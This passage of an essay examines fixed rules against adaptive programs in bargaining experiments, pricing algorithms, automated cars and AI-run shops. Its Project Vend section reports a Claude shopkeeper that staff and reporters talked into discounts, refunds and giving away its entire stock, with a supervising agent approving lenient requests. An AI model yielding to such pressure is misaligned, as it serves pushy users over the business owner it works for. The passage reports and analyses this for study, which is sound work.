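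Other bargaining experiments leave the same gap. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people traded chips in groups of three for real money. Programs then played the same games, but never in a group with people.

Experiments between programs do vary how firmly one side holds out. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. How patient the researchers told an agent to be accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. A company can choose this instruction freely, whatever delay really costs it, so the instruction resembles Schelling's bet with a third party. But more patience was not always better, because the best setting depended on the agent's role and the model. The agents also took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical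 benchmark, and this delay wasted 21–34% of the possible surplus.

### When holding firm beats prediction

Few experiments test whether people playing against an adaptive program do better by sticking to a fixed rule than by negotiating. The closest is the market game in *Rage Against the Machines*, where constant high output worked well against the best-response program.

Dürsch and colleagues counted how many people played roughly like this, producing at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the best-response program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of returning players did so. Against an imitating program, which does not give way, the share fell from 15% of first-time players to 11% of returning players. This suggests some people learned when rigid play is profitable.

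The researchers compared people with a simulated player that perfectly predicted the program's next output, including its random errors. This player chose the most profitable reply in each round but ignored how its choices would affect later rounds. Returning players earned more than it did against three of the five programs. Influencing what an opponent does next can therefore be more profitable than predicting it perfectly.

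This is only indirect evidence for fixed rules, because participants chose their own tactics and some successful tactics weren't rigid. The programs also followed simple learning rules and didn't choose their moves to influence people in return.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a program and a person divide $10 in every round. The program offers the person a whole number of dollars, and if the person rejects the offer, both get nothing that round. The person has decided to reject anything below a fixed amount. The program starts at $1 and raises its offer by $1 after every rejection. Once the person accepts, the program keeps making the same offer.

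| Smallest offer the person accepts | What the program keeps per round | Person's total after 10 rounds | Person's total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | $10 | $100 |
| $3 | $7 | $24 | $294 |
| $6 | $4 | $30 | $570 |
| $9 | $1 | $18 | $828 |

A person who insists on $6 loses five rounds while the program learns this, then gets $6 in every later round. Insisting is more profitable in longer games because the person still loses only five rounds.

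Another person also starts by asking for $6 but lowers their demand by a dollar after each rejection. In a long game, the program's best response is to keep offering $1 until they accept. They too get nothing for the first five rounds, but then get only $1 a round, for a total of $95 after 100 rounds.

The fixed demand works here because four conditions hold.

**The two sides have something to gain together.** A rejection costs the program money, so the person can threaten it. The person has no such threat in a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, where the best protection is to be unpredictable. Dürsch and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which people were not very good at this. They also cite a 2002 study in which learning programs responded to people's mistakes in games of this type, but the adjustments were too small to earn the programs much. Programs have improved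 a great deal since then.

The rule rewards compliance and punishes breaches. Someone who rejects every offer gives the program no reason to make a better one, and someone who accepts every offer gets $1.

**The program can't earn more by exploiting the rule than by complying.** Suppose the person demands $6 but never rejects two offers in a row. If the program always offers $1, the person accepts every second offer, so the program averages $4.50 and the person averages 50 cents. The program would get only $4 by complying. If the person demands $5 instead, the program does better by complying, which earns it $5.

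**The program can learn the rule and has a reason to respond to it.** Many programs make the same offer to everyone. Suppose some people insist on $6 and the rest accept anything. If *s* is the share who insist, an offer of $1 earns the program 9 × (1 − *s*) dollars on average, while an offer of $6 earns it $4. The higher offer earns more only if over five-ninths of people (about 56%) insist. Below that share, those who insist get nothing and the rest get $1, while above it everyone gets $6. One person's rule therefore achieves nothing against a program that adapts only to the crowd, though it is useful against one that adapts to that person.

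The example also assumes that the program's offer is not fixed in advance. If the owner has fixed it at $3, a person who insists on $6 leaves both sides with nothing for as long as the game lasts.

### Do people keep to their rules?

People reject low offers more often when they think a machine is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, showed participants 24 proposed divisions of $10 that would give them between $1 and $6, and told some that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than those who had heard nothing about training.

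In a second experiment, the researchers told one group that only other people would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet it themselves. Participants received 5% of their share in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. They might be less willing to reject unfair offers if more money were at stake.

The researchers fixed the mix of offers in advance, so refusing an offer did not change later offers in that session. They also did not report results from the follow-up session. The experiments therefore show that people will pay a little to teach a machine, but not whether they gain from it.

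Evidence is mixed on whether people are as firm with machines as with other people. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that people often reject offers below 40% of the total from another person, but reject far fewer when they think the offer comes from a computer. Treiman and colleagues found no such difference. They suggest that their participants, who played online and saw only an outline of a human figure, may have felt little emotion towards either kind of partner.

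A rule also works only if the person enforces it even when doing so costs them money, and people who threatened GPT-5.2 followed through only about half the time. In the $10 example, if a person demands $6 but rejects low offers only half the time, the program averages $4.50 by offering $1. Meeting the demand would leave it only $4, so it should ignore the demand.

People could help the program learn faster by stating their rule in advance, but Anwar and Georgalos found that how often they do this depends on when they can chat. When people could chat with GPT-5.2 only before each game, one in five of their statements set out a rule for the whole game. When they could chat before every round, only about 3% did, whether their partner was GPT-5.2 or a person.

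### A bias and a chosen rule

A program that optimizes against a person responds to what the person does, whatever the reason for it. Someone who rejects $3 out of anger will get the same offers as someone who rejects it as a matter of policy. But a person who chooses a rule can first work out the program's best response to it. Nobody chooses a bias this way, so whether the program's best response is good for the person is a matter of luck.

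Some biases happen to help the people who have them. Anger at unfair offers can work as a commitment to reject them, because angry people don't stop to calculate what they lose by rejecting an offer. But a liking for regular patterns hurts people when a program controls the rewards, because the program can use a pattern to lead them to whatever choices its owner wants.

The same bias can also help in one game and hurt in another. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role. They told some participants that their answers would train an AI to respond to proposals in a later session, where either they or other people would make the proposals. Someone who accepted $1 would get the dollar now and could teach the AI to accept $1 too, so they might keep $9 if they later made the proposals. Rejecting the offer would lose the dollar and make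 the AI harder to bargain with.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than deliberation. A person who had chosen the rule to improve their own payoff would have dropped it when the roles changed. But participants may have rejected the offers to teach the AI to be fair, in which case rejecting them would not be a mistake.

A chosen rule can also become a habit. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports, from five ultimatum-game studies, that people who had trained an AI continued to behave differently afterwards. A person who gets used to rejecting offers below $6 to teach a program may keep doing so against a program that doesn't learn, where each rejection only loses them money.

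## Fixed and flexible systems in markets and traffic

Companies already run fixed and adaptive programs in shops and on public roads, where they affect far more people than any experiment does, but these programs are harder to learn from. An experimenter can pair some people with a fixed program and others with a flexible one, while someone studying a market sees only the programs sellers chose and usually has to infer the programs' rules and why others respond as they do.

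### Pricing formulas as commitments

A pricing program sets a seller's prices by formula, often using rivals' prices as an input. It may change prices every few minutes while its owner leaves the formula alone for weeks, so the formula can work as a commitment. Salcedo (2016) modelled it this way in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*. In the model, each firm commits to a formula for a while but can revise it from time to time, and rivals can discover it. Salcedo showed that, within certain ranges of the model's parameters, the firms inevitably end up colluding.

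One of Salcedo's examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two firms. Each earns 2 per day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1 uses a program that plays Tit for Tat and matches firm 2's price almost at once. Suppose firm 1 changes its program before the second day with probability µ. If firm 2 charges the low price on both days, it earns 1 on the first day, then 1 on the second if the program is the same and at most 3 if it has changed, so its expected total is at most 2 + 2µ. If firm 2 charges the high price on both days, it earns 2 on the first day and another 2 on the second if the program is the same, so its expected total is at least 4 − 2µ. The high price is therefore better whenever µ is below ½, even if firm 2 cares only about those two days.

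In Salcedo's model, each firm has time to work out its rival's formula before the rival changes it. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) interprets the time between changes differently. It attributes collusion to programs that respond quickly and commit their owners for a while.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) examines what each feature contributes. In its example, two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*r* units. Only one firm has a program, and the rival maximises only its current-period profit. The table shows the extreme cases.

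| What the program can do | Program's price | Rival's price | Program's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special: both firms set prices at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commit to a price, but not react to the rival | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| React instantly, but not commit for longer | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| React instantly and commit to a formula | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
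| Cartel, for comparison | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When firms compete on price, one that only commits to a price and cannot react gains very little, and its rival gains more. If the firm fixes a high price, its rival can raise its own price too and still undercut it. In Chicken, by contrast, the driver who commits gets the larger payoff.

The fourth row is a market version of the five-state machine. The program charges 1.93 if the rival charges exactly 2.15, and otherwise charges (2 + *r*)/3, which is its most profitable reply to a price of *r*. The rival's best alternative to 2.15 is 1.14. The program then charges 1.05 and the rival earns 0.76, no more than it earns by charging 2.15. The program's owner earns more than its share of a cartel's profits, and consumers can end up worse off than under a cartel.

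The owner has to commit to rewarding an obedient rival, but not to punishing a disobedient one, because the firm would undercut a disobedient rival anyway. Once the rival has set its price at 2.15, the firm could charge 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21. A rival who expected that would never charge 2.15. The formula prevents the firm from charging 1.38 in response.

The program doesn't need to react instantly. If it can reprice every 15 minutes and its rival every hour, it can charge a price that responds to the rival's current price for three-quarters of each hour. With full commitment, being able to do this about half the time is enough for the owner to earn more than its share of cartel profits.

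The rival doesn't have to know about the program. Brown and MacKay also simulated a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and moves its price in whichever direction has been more profitable. When it tries a lower price, the program quickly lowers its own, so the rival gains few customers and learns that price cuts aren't profitable. Such a rival would reach competitive prices if both firms set prices at the same time, but the program can push its prices above that level.

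### How often sellers change their prices

Real sellers differ greatly in how quickly they can change prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected frequent price data on allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

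This fits the third row of the table, where the firm that reacts fastest charges less and earns more. But the retailers chose their own speeds, and a shop whose customers rarely compare prices might charge more and also have less reason to change its prices often. To estimate the effect on the whole market, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' prices and market shares and used it to simulate a market in which all five set prices at the same time. They estimate that, compared with this simulated market, the differences in technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lower consumer surplus by 4%.

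According to Brown and MacKay, Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations that adopted pricing programs changed prices more often and charged more. An early version of that study found that prices rose only in places with two competing stations that had both adopted a program. That looks more like collusion, or like two firms committing at once, than like one firm coercing another.

Byrne and colleagues (2025) studied a petrol market in which one retailer, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and react to its rivals' prices. They concluded that differences in pricing speed raise prices. The settlement makes this more convincing than a comparison between firms that chose their own speeds, although the study covers only one market.

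There is some evidence of commitment as well as speed. According to Brown and MacKay, Musolff (2024) found that independent sellers on Amazon stick to pricing rules to some degree. Some of these rules undercut a rival for a time, then return to a higher price. Companies that supply pricing software advertise that sellers can "set it and forget it". One offers a basic version that reprices every hour and a premium version that reacts within 90 seconds.

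Firms sometimes design their pricing formulas without considering their competitors' formulas. Two sellers on Amazon once offered the same book about flies, one at 0.9983 times the other's price and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million in just over 50 rounds, and the actual price reached nearly $24 million. Both programs were rigid and predictable, but neither owner can have gained from this.

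A newer question is whether a firm might deliberately choose a pricing program that learns slowly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) treats the speed of learning as a strategic choice. It distinguishes final prices, which may be competitive, from the profits firms earn before reaching them. Those profits would not affect a long-run average, but a real firm discounts the future, so a slow decline in prices can be very valuable to it. The paper is theoretical, and it describes earlier work on choosing algorithms strategically as numerical.

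### Cars that always give way

In traffic, the predictable player has often been a machine that yields too readily. An automated car that always stops for people is like a driver in Chicken who always swerves, so other people do best by going first.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) predicted, before there were many automated cars on the road, that pedestrians would be able to step out in front of them with impunity. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary, the paper argues that people who cross a street without a traffic light are already playing Chicken with drivers, and that automated cars avoid risk by design. Millard-Ball thought this advantage for pedestrians might encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, but could also put people off the cars, because they would be slow in cities.

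The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the prediction assumes people can tell which cars drive themselves. Suppose being hit is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, automated cars always stop, and human drivers fail to stop for 1% of the people who step out. A pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should step out only if fewer than one car in 1,000 would fail to stop, so more than 90% of the cars would have to be automated. A pedestrian who can recognise an automated car can step out in front of it even if it is the only one on the road.

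The best measurements of how people treat these cars come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo has released some of its cars' recordings of surrounding traffic to researchers. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each for human drivers who changed lanes into the space in front of another car.

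| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the driver cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap drivers left in front of the Waymo car was about two metres shorter, but they left very small gaps less often. The difference in medians was almost the same when the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

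Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some drivers may take advantage of a car that they know will brake and won't accelerate to close the gap. Others may feel safer in front of a car that brakes smoothly and reliably, which is reasonable and not exploitative. The recordings contain positions and speeds, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. The last row of the table suggests another possibility. In over 90% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the other driver was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking. Drivers who are pulling away need less room, and the researchers did not match cases on the difference in speed.

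Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars plan for an extra two metres of space. That is sensible if drivers are calmly judging the risk, but if they are exploiting the car, a larger gap makes it easier to cut in front of it.

Other researchers disagree about how common exploitation is. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews a test in which people followed an automated Chevrolet Bolt more closely than they would follow a human driver and might have been able to exploit it by merging abruptly. A later study doubted this and attributed people's reactions to how much they trust the technology, regardless of how the car drives. The review also warns of bias in data that automated cars collect themselves. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians gave way more often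 to automated cars than to human drivers, the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicted. It suggests that people are wary of cars whose decisions they don't understand. However, it studied near-collisions generated by a trained model, and people may become less wary as they get used to the cars.

Individual accounts suggest that people exploit robotaxis. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that robotaxis in Wuhan brake hard "all the time" because local drivers cut in front of them. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, a driver describes going first at stop signs, even without the right of way, because the Waymo will wait. People can also exploit a whole fleet. In San Francisco, 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once, and the company stopped offering rides until the next morning, according to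 Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026). These accounts show that exploitation happens but not how often, because people rarely report ordinary, cooperative driving.

### Making the cars more assertive

Waymo has since changed how its cars drive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that this was necessary for the service to grow in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian described a Waymo accelerating as soon as they had cleared the front of it. In a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley explained that the cars used to let the other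 driver go first whenever both reached a four-way stop together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first.

The comparison with a "nice guy who's tired of being taken advantage of" is Bindley's. Ludwick talked about traffic flow, so the company's public explanation doesn't establish that exploitation was the reason for the change. Bindley's article also doesn't report how often people cut in front of the cars before and after the change. A car that takes its turn at a stop sign is only using its right of way, which is much milder than committing to go straight in Chicken.

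The theory suggests that to stop people from pushing in, a car would have to keep some chance of not giving way, or pedestrians could ignore it. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the *Sequential Chicken* model on a real vehicle. In the model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point and repeatedly choose between slow and fast. Each becomes more likely to give way as the distance shrinks, but always keeps some chance of not giving way. The penalty for the pedestrian might be no more than the discomfort of a vehicle passing too close.

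Soni and Fox programmed a small one-seat vehicle to play this way at up to 0.2 metres a second. They asked 27 people to cross in front of it 20 times each, walking slowly to match its speed. A safety passenger could cut the power and had to do so three times. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger, who they knew would always give way, and would have been less aggressive without this protection.

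The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model best if they considered a collision as bad as a three-second delay, a very low figure that probably reflects the safe, slow setting. They won 57% of the conflicts, but this does not measure how well the strategy works, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. The study also did not compare this vehicle with one that always yields.

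An operator has good reasons not to copy the threat on public roads, where a rare failure to yield could kill someone. Waymo told Bindley that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers do. That figure doesn't measure whether other people take advantage of the cars. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services. These incidents could reflect assertive driving, ordinary errors or more cars on the road.

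Waymo's cars are fixed programs only between software updates, because the company can watch how people respond to the current version and release another.

### Shopkeepers that customers can talk round

Language models have recently begun to run small shops, where customers can argue with them. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Anthropic's staff talked it into handing out discount codes and a few free items. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

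The model cut prices when customers pressed it but raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. The best response to a shopkeeper like this is to keep asking for discounts. Because the model changed its prices under pressure, it was as easy to exploit as the machine that always cooperates.

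A later report in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, with newer models and better tools. The shop did much better and rarely had a losing week. Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the changes that helped most. The model now had to look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones.

A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It had to approve financial decisions, and discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Restricting discounts did little good because customers could still get the money through refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. These cost the shop more than discounts would, because it gave up all the revenue. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic suspects that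 the model's training to be helpful made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

Anthropic cannot isolate the effect of the procedures because it also changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and kept no unchanged shop for comparison. The staff who were the shop's customers also grew tired of pressing for deals. And the procedures mainly prevented careless quotes, so their success is only indirect evidence that a firm rule holds up against a determined customer.

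Determined customers still beat the agent. Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the set-up, and they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters were looking for weaknesses, so ordinary shoppers would probably have caused smaller losses.

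Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public, and coverage of them varies with the source and the date. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described an AI-run café in Stockholm two weeks after it opened, when curiosity alone might have brought in customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a September visit to the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, which had no customers and was losing money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs, and admitted that writing about it helped the company. Firms publicise their experiments and reporters look for mishaps, so an uneventful month rarely becomes news.

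One of those mishaps involved Luna, Andon Market's AI manager, which dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written the shop's policy, then forgotten it and had to be reminded. A finite automaton cannot forget its table. Until Luna applied the policy, the employee had no more reason to arrive on time than if Luna had never written it.
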